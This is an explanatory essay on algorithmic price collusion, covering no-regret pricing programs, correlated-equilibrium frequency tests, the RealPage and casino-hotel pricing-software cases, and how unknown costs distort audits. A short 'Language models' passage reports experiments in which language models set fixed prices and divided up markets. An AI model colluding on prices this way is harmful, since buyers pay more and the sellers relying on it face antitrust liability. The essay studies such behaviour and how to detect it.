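Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) show in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can arise without threats or programs that learn badly, the two causes described so far. One of their two sellers runs a no-regret program, meaning that its average external regret shrinks towards zero whatever its rival does. The rival draws its price from the same distribution in every round, regardless of what the learner charges.

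Suppose two sellers offer an identical good that costs them nothing to supply, and each round one buyer will pay up to €100 for it. If the rival draws its price uniformly between €0 and €100, a learner that charges €x sells with probability 1 − x/100. Its best price is €50, which earns it €25 a round on average. The rival sells whenever it draws a price below €50, so it averages €12.50 a round. The buyer pays €37.50 on average, although the Nash price is close to zero.

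Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a rival pricing uniformly at random always gets a fixed share of the monopoly profit against any no-regret program. The share in the proof is only about 1%, but it does not shrink as the price steps become finer. The no-regret learner benefits too. If the rival averages a fraction c of the highest price, it must have charged at least c/2 of that price in at least a share c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have won at least half the sales in those rounds by always charging c/2 of the highest price, which would have earned it an average of at least c²/8. Since it has no regret in the long run, it must earn at least that much.

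The rival can do much better than drawing prices uniformly. It can use the distribution from the coarse correlated equilibrium of Bertrand's game, in which the chance of a price of at least x is B/x. The learner earns about B on average at any price from B upwards, so a tiny adjustment is enough to make it settle near the top, at €98 if prices are whole euros. The rival then undercuts it most of the time and earns about

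B · ln(100/B)

per round. This is largest at B = 100/e, or about €36.79, where it equals B. Both sellers therefore earn about €37, and the buyer pays about €74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the rival's best distribution for up to 200 price steps and found nearly the same values, though they have no general proof.

This record fails the frequency test by a wide margin. Because the learner always charges €98, an analyst can derive the joint frequencies from the separate ones and calculate each seller's regret. The learner has almost no regret, but the rival's is about €60, because it could have earned €97 a round by charging €97 every time. The record would also fail the coarse version of the test.

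Yet the rival is not making a mistake, because if it charged €97 every time, the learner would soon drop to €96 and take all the sales. The rival could have earned the €60 only if the learner had never reacted. If the learner's program also guarantees vanishing swap regret, Hartline explains, a rival can't earn more in the long run than it would by committing to the best fixed distribution of prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use this to show that the two programs form an approximate Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which means neither seller could gain much in the long run by switching to any other program, including one that uses threats.

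Low swap regret therefore guarantees prices near cost in this market only if both sellers have it. Some weaker methods also lead to competitive prices when both sellers use them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this for "mean-based" programs, which almost never choose a price that has done clearly worse on average than another. Many standard methods are mean-based. But the proof allows for a learning period that grows at least as fast as k³ᵏ, where k is the number of possible prices, which is about 10⁷⁸ rounds for 20 prices. Bichler and colleagues saw much faster convergence in simulations.

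None of this extends to stateless Q-learning. Hartline relates it to "follow the leader", a rule that always picks the price with the highest total profit so far. If two prices take turns earning 1 while the other earns 0, the rule can choose the wrong one every time and earn nothing. Always charging either price would have earned about 0.5 per round on average. Q-learning's regret need not vanish, so no theorem guarantees that its frequencies will pass the test.

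### Language models

A seller could also ask a large language model to set its prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite two 2024 experiments with such models. Fish and colleagues found price fixing in a Bertrand market, and Lin and colleagues found that models divided up markets when they chose quantities.

The frequency test uses only the actions and the stage game, so it applies to language models just as it does to Q-learning. If two models both charge the monopoly price in the two-price game, they fail the test with a total regret of about 6, whatever reasons they gave for the price.

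Market division requires the analyst to define the game more carefully. Suppose two sellers could each serve two regions, but each serves only one. An analyst who includes both sellers in each region's game finds that the absent seller could profit by entering, so the record fails the test. If the analyst includes only the sellers active in each region, each region appears to have a monopolist choosing its best quantity, and the analyst finds no regret.

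### Prices after firms adopt pricing software

Field studies examine what happens to prices when firms start using pricing software. The best-known one covers German petrol stations between 2016 and 2019. As Klein summarises the 2020 version, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu inferred when each station had adopted the software from changes in how it set prices. After correcting for stations choosing whether to adopt, they found that margins rose at stations with competitors. Where two competing stations had both adopted, margins rose by 28% on average. A margin of 10 cents a litre would become 12.8 cents, so the pump price would rise by much less than 28%.

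Klein considers the gradual increase consistent with programs learning to coordinate, but it is just as consistent with programs that slowly stopped trying low prices. The researchers treated the software as a black box, so the study does not show how the programs would have responded to a price cut. An analyst could match competing stations' prices by time, but calculating regret would also require knowing how many customers each station would have gained or lost at other prices.

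Two rules on petrol prices offer some evidence on the effect of timing. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* reports that most academic work links this rule to higher prices and tacit collusion. It also reports that Germany's disclosure system, which lets stations choose when to change prices, has increased competition. The contrast fits the simulations, but the two markets differ in many other ways.

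Eschenbaum and Meylahn cite a 2026 study by Calder-Wang and Kim that links US landlords' use of common pricing software, including products from RealPage, with higher apartment rents during economic recoveries. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, notes evidence that such software makes rents more responsive to the market and can lower them in downturns. Higher rents in a recovery could therefore come partly from a quicker response to rising demand, even if the landlords were not coordinating.

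Shared pricing software can also raise prices without any of the learning described above. Klein describes a model by Harrington in which an outside company designs a pricing program for several competing firms. The company knows its program may compete against a copy of itself, so it makes the program less aggressive. In that model, prices rise even if only one firm adopts the program.

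## Does a pass or a failure indicate collusion?

Chambers and colleagues suggest that collusion between two sellers may show up in the frequency test as frequencies that fit a correlated equilibrium but no Nash equilibrium. Hartline and several co-authors take nearly the opposite view. They consider sellers in a correlated equilibrium to be competing, and think an authority should worry when the sellers' prices fit no correlated equilibrium.

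### Two readings of correlated equilibrium

Chambers and colleagues make their suggestion in one sentence of their conclusion, without spelling out the argument. Presumably, the argument is that a cartel could play the mediator's role. Sellers who respond optimally to each other and choose independently are in a Nash equilibrium, so if they respond optimally but their frequencies fit no Nash equilibrium, something must have linked their choices.

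The promotion game shows why a cartel might want to play a correlated equilibrium. Under Aumann's distribution, HH, HL and LH each occur with probability one third. No Nash equilibrium gives both sellers as much as they earn this way, and neither has to threaten the other. The resulting frequencies fit a correlated equilibrium but no Nash equilibrium.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that a seller does not collude by responding optimally, or nearly so, to the market it faces. They define collusion as an agreement, possibly tacit, to keep prices higher than would be best for each seller individually, given what the others charge. They also argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices. For example, hotels in a business district face higher demand during the week, and every hotel knows what day it is, so their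 prices rise and fall together.

| | Chambers and colleagues | Hartline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely source of correlation** | A mediator, or communication before play | Information about demand that all sellers have |
| **Benchmark for competition** | Nash equilibrium | Correlated equilibrium |
| **Whose conduct counts** | All sellers together | Each seller separately |
| **Suspicious result** | Fits a correlated equilibrium but no Nash equilibrium | Fits no correlated equilibrium |

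Hartline and colleagues do not accept the weaker coarse condition as a standard of competition, and an example shows why. Scaled to euros, two sellers have costs of €10 and €20, and each buyer values each product at anything from €0 to €100. The equilibrium prices are about €50 and €55. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at €50 or less. It charges them €30 and everyone else €66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more by charging €60 whenever it charged €66, so it has swap regret. By charging two prices, the seller revealed that it could tell the buyers apart, and the swap regret standard requires it to use that information competitively.

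The two readings differ on which source of correlated equilibrium an authority should suspect, not on any theorem. Chambers and colleagues themselves list rational behaviour under private information as a source, alongside collusion and communication before play.

### Innocent causes of correlation

Sellers can produce the pattern that Chambers and colleagues find suspicious by drifting from one Nash equilibrium to another. Suppose the first shop holds the regular price for 30 weeks while the second promotes. Then the second shop's program fails to renew its promotion, the first shop starts one, and both continue this way for 20 weeks. In every settled week the shops are in a Nash equilibrium, HL at first and LH later, so neither could gain by changing its price.

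Apart from the brief changeover, the first shop charges H 60% of the time and the second 40%. No Nash equilibrium has these frequencies. An analyst who assumed that the shops chose independently each week would conclude that they were forgoing a combined 0.16 a week. But the frequencies fit a correlated equilibrium with HL in 60% of weeks and LH in 40%, which is what happened.

An analyst can sometimes rule this explanation out. In each of the promotion game's three Nash equilibria, the two sellers' frequencies of H add up to 1, so they also add up to 1 in any mixture of the three. If both shops charge H in 60% of weeks, the sum is 1.2, so drift alone cannot explain it. In other games, the analyst can likewise find all the Nash equilibria and check whether the observed frequencies are a weighted average of the equilibrium frequencies.

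This check can fail to detect shared information about demand. Suppose 60% of weeks are busy and 40% are quiet, and both shops know in advance which is which. The table shows how much a shop gains by promoting instead of holding the regular price.

| | Rival at H | Rival at L |
|---|---|---|
| **Busy weeks (60%)** | −1 | −2 |
| **Quiet weeks (40%)** | 4 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | 1 | −1 |

A shop should hold the regular price in every busy week and promote in every quiet one, whatever its rival does, so neither shop needs to know or guess the other's price. But the average gains are the same as in the promotion game, so an analyst who knows only average profits will test the shops against that game. Each shop charges H 60% of the time, which fits a correlated equilibrium of that game but no Nash equilibrium.

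Better price data would make the verdict less accurate. The shops always match prices, so an analyst with dated prices but no information on demand would conclude that each shop could have gained 1 a week by switching, when its true regret is zero.

Hartline gives the general reason why this kind of evidence cannot identify a mediator. Sellers with suitable private information could produce on their own any joint pattern that a mediator could induce with private suggestions. If we replace each suggestion with a piece of information that the seller happens to have, a seller that was willing to follow the suggestion will choose the same price. The converse also holds, because a mediator can suggest whatever price each seller would have chosen.

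Such a pattern is therefore weak evidence of collusion, even in games that allow it, unless the authority also knows where the correlation came from.

### A vendor that serves both sellers

A mediator may really exist, which is a difficulty for Hartline and colleagues. If both coffee-machine shops buy price recommendations from the same software vendor, the vendor can do exactly what Aumann's mediator does. Both shops would follow its advice and have no swap regret, yet they would earn more than by taking turns, and fewer weeks would have a promotion for buyers.

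Hartline and colleagues (2024) say that their test identifies vendors' algorithms that are known to reach supra-competitive prices, but this vendor would pass. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) treats the manipulation of a learning algorithm as a problem only when it lifts both sellers' prices and profits above those in correlated equilibria, a definition that excludes the vendor's scheme.

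How much this matters depends on the market. The test would catch a vendor that recommended €80 to both sellers under the linear demand used earlier, or one that recommended H to both shops every week in the promotion game. A colluding vendor can pass the test only if the game has correlated equilibria that are more profitable than competition and its recommendations follow one of them.

A vendor can also change the game by making it less attractive to ignore the advice. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels allege that Cendyn, which supplies pricing software called Rainmaker, requires a special override to depart from its recommended room rates and scores each hotel on how often it does so.

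Suppose a vendor recommends H to both shops every week, and overriding the recommendation costs a shop at least 1 in staff time or lost goodwill. A shop would gain only 1 by promoting alone, so overriding is not profitable. If the analyst subtracts the cost of overriding from profits, the shops pass. If the analyst counts only what customers pay, each shop has a swap regret of 1 a week. The analyst should leave the cost out, because the arrangement under investigation created it.

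### Failures without collusion

A failed test can be just as hard to interpret. Hartline compares a seller that deliberately posts a high price, expecting rivals to follow, with one that posts the same price without knowing whether it is a good one. An auditor can't tell the two apart by their prices. Neither responds optimally, so neither is competitive under the definition.

Hartline and colleagues accept this, writing in 2024 that a seller that fails to respond optimally may plausibly not be colluding, but that their method can't clear it. They defend a strict standard by arguing that any seller can use a program with vanishing swap regret, so the market loses little if the law forbids all others. That may be a good argument for a rule about pricing software, but it doesn't make a failure evidence of collusion. In the simulations described earlier, some programs kept prices high only because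 they had never learned that undercutting is profitable.

The 2025 paper adds that the audit evaluates one run of a program rather than the program itself, so a seller could fail because of an unlucky start and pass after restarting the same software.

Hotels can also fail the test because the analyst's demand model is wrong. In the linear market, suppose the 48 in the demand formula is really 60 on busy days and 36 on quiet ones. Two hotels that know this will charge the Nash price each day, which is €50 on busy days and €30 on quiet ones. An analyst who uses average demand will calculate a single competitive price of €40. If the two kinds of day are equally common, both hotels fail, each with an apparent regret of about €40 a day. In a market like this, where correlated and Nash equilibrium coincide, changes in demand can produce the result that Hartline and colleagues treat as the warning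 sign of collusion.

### What each result could mean

| Result | Example | Collusive explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fits a Nash equilibrium** | Both shops at H half the time | The shops agreed to take turns | The shops chose independently |
| **Fits only a correlated equilibrium** | One shop at H 60% of the time, the other 40% | The shops agreed how to divide the promotion weeks, or a vendor coordinated them | The shops drifted between Nash equilibria or used the same information about demand |
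| **Fits neither, with high prices** | Both sellers at €80 when the Nash price is €40 | An agreement or the threat of retaliation keeps prices up | The programs learned badly, or the analyst underestimated costs or demand |
| **Fits neither, with low prices** | Both sellers at €30 when the Nash price is €40 | A price war is punishing a seller that undercut the cartel | New sellers are trying to win customers, or the analyst overestimated costs or demand |

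A failure with persistently high prices is the most useful of these results, because it rules out every explanation in which both sellers were responding optimally in the game as the analyst specified it. The remaining explanations are collusion, poor learning or a mistake in that specification. The size of the regret helps assess the last explanation, since a small error in estimated cost can't account for each seller's regret of €640 at €80.

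A fit with Nash equilibrium does not rule out collusion. Suppose a cartel keeps both shops at H for half the year, and then a price war keeps both at L for the other half. Each shop has charged H half the time, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, so the cartel passes both tests.

### Why American law requires an agreement

None of the four results is itself illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal cartel law, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read this as requiring some form of agreement, which the Third Circuit, quoting earlier cases, describes as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". As noted earlier, Harrington and Sethi disagree about whether programs that learn to collude without communicating can meet this requirement.

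Courts insist on an agreement partly because high parallel prices have lawful causes. In a market with few sellers, each seller can see that its rivals would match a price cut, so none of them cuts. In 1939 and 1946, courts found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement, but by 1993 the Supreme Court was describing tacit collusion as not in itself unlawful (Hartline and colleagues, 2024).

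Finding a remedy is also a problem. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. A rule requiring low swap regret would come close to such an order, because swap regret takes rivals' prices as given. Such a rule would be hard to impose on a human manager, who can't help anticipating a price war. A firm can more easily comply through its choice of software, which is the best reason to think the law could treat programs differently from people.

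Plaintiffs rarely have direct proof of an agreement, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. The Third Circuit requires parallel conduct and "plus factors", which are facts that make an agreement more likely than independent action. It names at least three types: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances exchanged between competitors.

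Conduct against self-interest is the closest legal counterpart to swap regret. The court defines it as conduct that would be irrational if the firm operated in a competitive market. A seller with large swap regret comes close to meeting this definition, because it passed up profits it could have earned at its rivals' actual prices. But the court adds that, in a market with few sellers, a motive and conduct against self-interest may show only that each seller expected the others to react. Regret calculations leave out those reactions, so they cannot rule out this explanation.

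In the casino-hotel case, the test result depends heavily on which profits the analyst counts. A hotel that fills a room can also profit from the guest's gambling. The court cites state figures that put gambling at about 72% of the casinos' revenue in 2017 and rooms at about 11%. Suppose two hotels face the linear demand used earlier, and each guest brings in another €20 of profit from gambling. The Nash price of a room then drops from €40 to €25. If both hotels charge €40, each has a regret of €90, but an analyst who looked only at room revenue would find none.

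Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, the court must decide whether the agreement restrains trade unreasonably. For most agreements, the court applies the *rule of reason*: it studies the market and weighs harm to competition against benefits. For a few kinds, including price-fixing among competitors, it applies the *per se rule* and condemns the agreement without that inquiry. If competitors deal only with a common vendor, lawyers call the vendor the hub and the competitors the spokes. The per se rule then applies only if the plaintiff shows a "rim", an agreement that connects the competitors to each other.

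Hartline and colleagues (2025) classify their proposed audit as a per se rule because a seller that failed it would be breaking the law without further inquiry. They add a role for the rule of reason, since an authority would have to decide which costs are plausible for the seller. Their per se rule would be new, because a seller would be condemned on its own pricing record, without the agreement that the existing rule requires.

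### Shared pricing software in court

Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results on algorithmic price-fixing claims against casino-hotels that used Cendyn's software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, a case about Las Vegas, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in April 2026. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a law firm advisory, the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let such claims survive a motion to dismiss. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict between the two rulings.

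The guests allege that each hotel fed its current, non-public prices and occupancy into Rainmaker, knew that its competitors were doing the same, and accepted the recommended rate 90% of the time. They say the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. They also quote a former Cendyn executive who urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The lower court had found no agreement among the hotels, partly because they adopted the software at different times over a fourteen-year period. The Third Circuit replied that the alleged conspiracy was the hotels' continuing use of the software, not their decision to adopt it.

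The court accepted the allegations as true, as courts must at that stage, and did not decide how Rainmaker works. It also took seriously a warning against punishing whole industries for using the same software, but distinguished the alleged conduct from firms merely using the same spreadsheet formulas. *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as a significant variable in such cases.

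The largest set of cases concerns RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. In filings on a settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge in July 2026, the Justice Department argues that each landlord's arrangement with RealPage was an agreement to align pricing. It says the landlords supplied sensitive data, used the resulting recommendations and understood that this was likely to align their prices.

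RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement prohibits the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. A court approved the deal in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public data when it recommends rents and stop training its models on data from active leases. The Justice Department says RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor.

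Several landlords have settled too. A judge gave final approval to the settlement with Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*), and a final judgment was entered as to LivCor (Mealey's, 2026, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*). The District of Columbia, which brought its own case, reached $9.3 million in settlements with two more landlords in September (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

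Renters sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, and the court approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). According to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*), the defendants deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who is right. The settlements therefore leave open whether RealPage's recommendations amounted to illegal price-fixing.

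### State and city rules

States and cities have also written their own rules. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, makes it illegal to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also lets plaintiffs sue under the state's antitrust law without alleging facts that tend to exclude independent action. New York's 2025 law on rents treats landlords as having agreed not to compete if they knowingly or recklessly follow software that pools data from several owners.

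San Francisco's 2024 ordinance bans rent-setting software that uses non-public data from competitors. Hartline and colleagues (2025) describe it too broadly, as a per se ban on automated rent-setting, and object that it also excludes programs that promote competition. Still, a landlord can break the ordinance without charging a high rent.

PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* (2026) describes how an increasingly complex set of state rules is replacing a few isolated restrictions. In *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, published by the free-market Reason Foundation, Terziev and Gulker (2026) call such legislation fragmented and vague, and say it leaves platforms and their users unsure how to avoid penalties.

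### What a test result could add to a case

The frequency test is of little use for enforcing rules about data. RealPage's compliance with its settlement depends on which data its software uses, and a monitor can check that directly. A vendor could break a ban on pooling confidential data while recommending the Nash price, or comply by using only public data and still recommend a pattern like Aumann's.

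A pass would not help sellers who had agreed on prices. The Third Circuit repeats the Supreme Court's view that prices are fixed when competitors agree on them, even if they don't always stick to the agreement. Two coffee-machine shops that agreed to take turns would pass the test and still face the per se rule. A pass helps more when sellers are accused on circumstantial evidence alone, because it shows that independent responses to some shared information could explain their frequencies.

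A failure could help plaintiffs most at the start of a case. To survive a motion to dismiss, a complaint needs enough facts to raise a reasonable expectation that discovery, when the parties must hand over documents, will reveal evidence of an agreement. But before discovery, plaintiffs don't have the sellers' logs. In the Atlantic City case, they relied on state data for each hotel's average room rate and occupancy. These data are recorded separately for each hotel, like the records the theorem starts from, but they are too coarse to show how often each hotel charged each rate.

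With full price frequencies and good estimates of costs and demand, a failure would rule out the common defence that each seller was making the best response, at its rivals' current prices, to information they all had. The sellers could still say that they priced in fear of retaliation, which is lawful without an agreement, or that their software was poor. To answer those defences, plaintiffs would need evidence such as exchanged data, penalties for overriding the vendor's prices, or messages about avoiding price wars.

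The size of the harm matters under the rule of reason, but regret does not measure how much buyers lost. In the linear market, when two sellers both charge €80, each has a regret of €640. Each seller's 24 customers pay €40 more than the Nash price, an overcharge of €960 per seller, excluding the losses of customers who stopped buying.

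## When costs and demand are unknown

The theorem of Chambers and colleagues assumes that each seller's profits are known. In practice, an authority has to estimate them from sellers' costs and how customers respond to prices, and a small error in either can reverse the test's result.

### How much the verdict depends on profits

Two profit differences determine which frequencies are compatible in the promotion game. Let g be what a seller gains by undercutting a rival at H, and l what it gains by holding H while its rival promotes. In the original game, g = 7 − 6 = 1 and l = 1 − 0 = 1. With other values, the first seller obeys a suggestion to charge H if

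g · q(HH) ≤ l · q(HL)

If both shops charge H with frequency s, the share of weeks at HH can now be at most ls/(l + g). As before, it must also be at least 2s − 1, so both conditions can hold only if

s ≤ (l + g)/(l + 2g)

The condition for obeying L gives a lower limit of l/(2l + g) in the same way.

With l = 1, the highest frequency of H compatible with correlated equilibrium is 2/3 if g = 1 and 3/4 if g = 0.5. Two shops that each charge H in 70% of weeks fail the test if g = 1 and pass if g = 0.5. Only the ratio of g to l matters, and 70% passes whenever g is at most three quarters of l. A lone promoter earns 7 in the original game. If the true figure were 6.75, the shops would pass, so an authority that overestimated this one profit by less than 4% would wrongly fail them.

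The effect of costs is easier to see in euros. Take the earlier example with a regular price of €100 and a promotional price of €60, and let the two shops sell coffee machines. Each sells three a week if their prices match. If only one runs a promotion, it sells six and its rival two. When each machine costs the shop c,

g = 6(60 − c) − 3(100 − c) = 60 − 3c

l = 2(100 − c) − 3(60 − c) = 20 + c

| Cost per machine | g | l | Lowest compatible frequency of H | Highest compatible frequency of H |
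|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 60 | 20 | 20% | 57% |
| €10 | 30 | 30 | 33% | 67% |
| €12 | 24 | 32 | 36% | 70% |
| €15 | 15 | 35 | 41% | 77% |
| €18 | 6 | 38 | 46% | 88% |
| €20 | 0 | 40 | 50% | 100% |

At a cost of €10, g and l are equal, so the limits are the same as in the original promotion game. Shops at 70% fail if a machine costs €10 and pass if it costs €12. Above €20, a promotion never pays, and in the only correlated equilibrium both shops always charge the regular price. The result also depends on demand. If machines cost €10 but a lone promoter sells an average of 5.85 a week instead of six, shops at 70% pass.

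The test compares what a seller would earn at two of its own prices while its rival's price stays the same. Rent, salaries and any other cost that doesn't depend on the seller's price cancel out, so errors in estimating them don't affect the result. The authority does need to know what one more machine costs the seller, which may be well below the average cost in its accounts.

Demand is harder to establish. To estimate how a shop's sales respond to its rival's price, an analyst needs records of both prices in the same week, and those records would also show the joint frequencies. An authority with only separate frequencies must estimate demand from other data, such as records from another town. In auctions, the analyst has to estimate only the bidders' costs, because the rules determine who wins at any combination of bids.

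### Why the authority must rule out some profits

If an authority didn't trust its estimates and failed sellers only when no profits at all could make their frequencies compatible, no seller would ever fail. Any frequencies would be compatible if every price always earned a seller the same profit, because the seller could never gain by switching.

The problem remains even if the authority rules out such flat profits. Suppose it knows only that promoting is more profitable when the rival charges H and that charging H is more profitable when the rival promotes, so g and l are positive but their sizes are unknown. Shops that choose independently and charge H with frequency s are in a Nash equilibrium if g · s = l · (1 − s). A frequency of 90% is therefore an equilibrium if g is one ninth of l, and each frequency strictly between 0 and 100% is an equilibrium for some ratio of g to l. The authority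 needs to know limits on the sizes of g and l, as well as their signs.

Even far better data wouldn't determine profits completely. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) studies a moderator who doesn't know the players' payoffs but can recommend actions and watch how the players respond. In one version, the moderator can learn each player's payoffs except for their unit of measurement and an added constant, neither of which affects the frequency test. The paper also identifies which changes to a game leave the responses the same when players choose their best action. An authority with a year of price frequencies is in a much weaker position because it can't choose what the sellers respond to.

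### Inferring costs from joint data

Economists who study online advertising face a similar problem, since they can see what advertisers bid but not what a click is worth to them. They usually assume a Nash equilibrium and infer click values from the bids. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, study auctions in which advertisers bid for places next to search results and pay for each click. They assume only that each advertiser has low external regret.

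Suppose a click is worth v to an advertiser. The auction's rules and the other advertisers' actual bids show how many clicks it would have received, and what it would have paid, if it had always bid some other amount z. If its regret is at most r, then for every z

v · (extra clicks from bidding z) − (extra payment from bidding z) ≤ r

The analyst knows neither v nor r, but everything else in the inequality comes from the data. On a graph of v against r, each alternative bid gives a straight line and rules out every pair on one side of it. The remaining pairs form the *rationalizable set* (different from the rationalizable prices discussed earlier), which must contain the true pair.

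The same method works for a seller's cost. Suppose dated records show that the two coffee-machine shops were at HH in 60% of weeks, at HL and LH in 10% each, and at LL in 20%. Each shop charged the regular price 70% of the time. Using the demand figures above, an analyst can calculate each shop's weekly averages:

| | Machines sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual prices** | 3.2 | €272 |
| **Always the regular price** | 2.7 | €270 |
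| **Always the promotional price** | 5.1 | €306 |

Always promoting would have brought in €34 more, but the shop would have had to buy 1.9 more machines. Always charging the regular price would have brought in €2 less and saved half a machine. A cost c and a regret r therefore fit the data if

r ≥ 34 − 1.9c and r ≥ 0.5c − 2

If a machine costs €10, the shop's regret is €15 a week. Regret is lowest, at €5.50 a week, where the two lines cross at a cost of €15. An authority that accepted regret of up to €10 a week could conclude only that the cost lies between about €12.60 and €24.

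Hartline considers it reasonable to pick the value with the smallest regret, which here means a cost of €15. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applies this rule to 120 bidders, trying every whole-number value from 1 to 60. The rule gives a single value for every bidder but one, whose regret was smallest at all the values from 49 to 52.

A single answer can still be wrong. If a machine really costs €10, the shop's regret is €15 a week, but the rule selects a higher cost, at which most of that regret disappears. Nisan and Noti, in *A “Quantal Regret” Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, assume instead that players are more likely to act in ways that give them low regret, without requiring the lowest. They tested the method on experiments in which they knew the players' true values, and Hartline reports that it predicted better than classical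 models.

The estimate also depends on the kind of regret. Swap regret adds the shop's two possible gains when both are positive, and the total is smallest, at €6.95, when the cost is about €17.90. Hartline points out that every value that fits low swap regret also fits low external regret. In the example, a limit of €10 on swap regret narrows the cost to between about €15.70 and €24.

The lines are straight when profit changes in proportion to the unknown quantity, as it does with the value of a click or the cost of a machine. Nekipelov and colleagues warn that in general games the set can take almost any shape. According to *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017), the shape generally depends on the bidder's learning algorithm, so it may help an analyst identify the algorithm as well as the bidder's value.

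Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to Microsoft's search auctions and found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated value. Each advertiser had some listings with almost no regret, but a large share of listings had regret well above zero. The researchers interpret the higher regret as a sign that advertisers were still learning how to bid on those listings. An authority should therefore expect some regret from sellers who are only learning.

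### Searching over costs with separate frequencies

Nekipelov and colleagues observe every bid in each auction. An authority that has only each seller's separate price frequencies can't calculate regret this way, but it can search for a cost that makes the frequencies compatible with correlated equilibrium. For each plausible cost, it calculates the profits and solves the linear program again. The sellers pass if the program has a solution for at least one of these costs.

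The two shops just described would pass if the plausible range included any cost between €12 and €20. Their dated records show regret of at least €5.50 a week whatever their cost. Their separate frequencies aren't enough to detect this, because shops that promoted at the same time less often could have had the same frequencies and no regret.

The search also takes more work than it would with joint data. With dated records, each seller's regret depends only on its own cost. Hartline and colleagues note that swap regret is a convex function of that cost, which makes its minimum easy to find. Without the dates, the unknown cost multiplies the unknown joint frequencies, so this shortcut no longer applies. The analyst also has to try the sellers' costs in combination, because a single joint distribution must meet every seller's equilibrium conditions at once. With 50 candidate costs per seller,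 that means solving 2,500 linear programs for two sellers and more than 300 million for five.

An upper bound on cost can be enough to show that a shop fails the test. Shops that charge H in 90% of weeks fail at every cost below €18.40. If wholesale invoices show that neither shop ever paid more than €15 for a machine, both shops fail, and each gave up at least €8.50 a week.

Yearly totals of sales and revenue would add a good deal of information, because they show what a shop actually sold. With two sellers, what the shop would have earned at a fixed price depends only on its costs, demand and how often its rival charged each price. The authority could therefore calculate the minimum regret of €5.50 in the example without knowing when each price was charged.

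### When high costs explain high prices

If a market has only one correlated equilibrium, an authority that doesn't know the sellers' costs doesn't know the competitive price either. In the linear market used earlier, a unit cost of c raises the Nash price from €40 to €40 + 0.75c. Suppose two sellers with no costs both charge €80, so that each has a regret of €640. The authority would calculate a regret of €250 each if it assumed a unit cost of €20, and €40 each if it assumed €40. If it assumed €53.33, it would calculate no regret, so the test could not distinguish a cartel with no costs from two competing sellers with unit costs of €53.33.

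Hartline and colleagues (2025) show that learning programs can produce this pattern even when they start with the correct cost. The researchers reuse the market from their example of the seller that recognised some buyers, with costs of €10 and €20, and allow prices in steps of €5. Both sellers use stateless Q-learning, and the researchers ran the market 100 times, for a million rounds each time.

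The programs usually settled at prices of €60 and €65, compared with €50 and €55 in the most profitable correlated equilibrium. The audit estimated the first seller's swap regret at about €1.20 a round using its true cost of €10, and about €0.30 using an assumed cost of €30. With a limit of €0.60 a round, the seller would fail if the authority knew its true cost, but pass if the authority considered €30 plausible.

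The reason is that €60 would be the best price against a rival at €65 if the seller's cost were higher, at about €26. Hartline and colleagues also calculated regret from the true demand instead of estimates, and it was lowest at an assumed cost of about €25. At that cost, regret vanished over time except for losses due to experimenting, but at the true cost it did not. To correct the mistake, the authority would therefore need better information about the seller's cost, not better demand data or a longer record.

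A seller could also deliberately enter a false cost in its pricing program. Hartline and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because the program would then only be following its instructions. They suggest the law could require outside vendors' programs to log the costs users enter. A log would have exposed the sellers in the experiment, because their programs had the true costs, but it would not expose a seller that had entered a false one.

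If the authority sets its range of costs too low, it makes the opposite mistake and fails sellers who are competing. Suppose two sellers in the linear market have costs of €20 and charge the Nash price of €55. An authority that considers only costs up to €10 will calculate a regret of at least €22.50 for each seller and fail them both.

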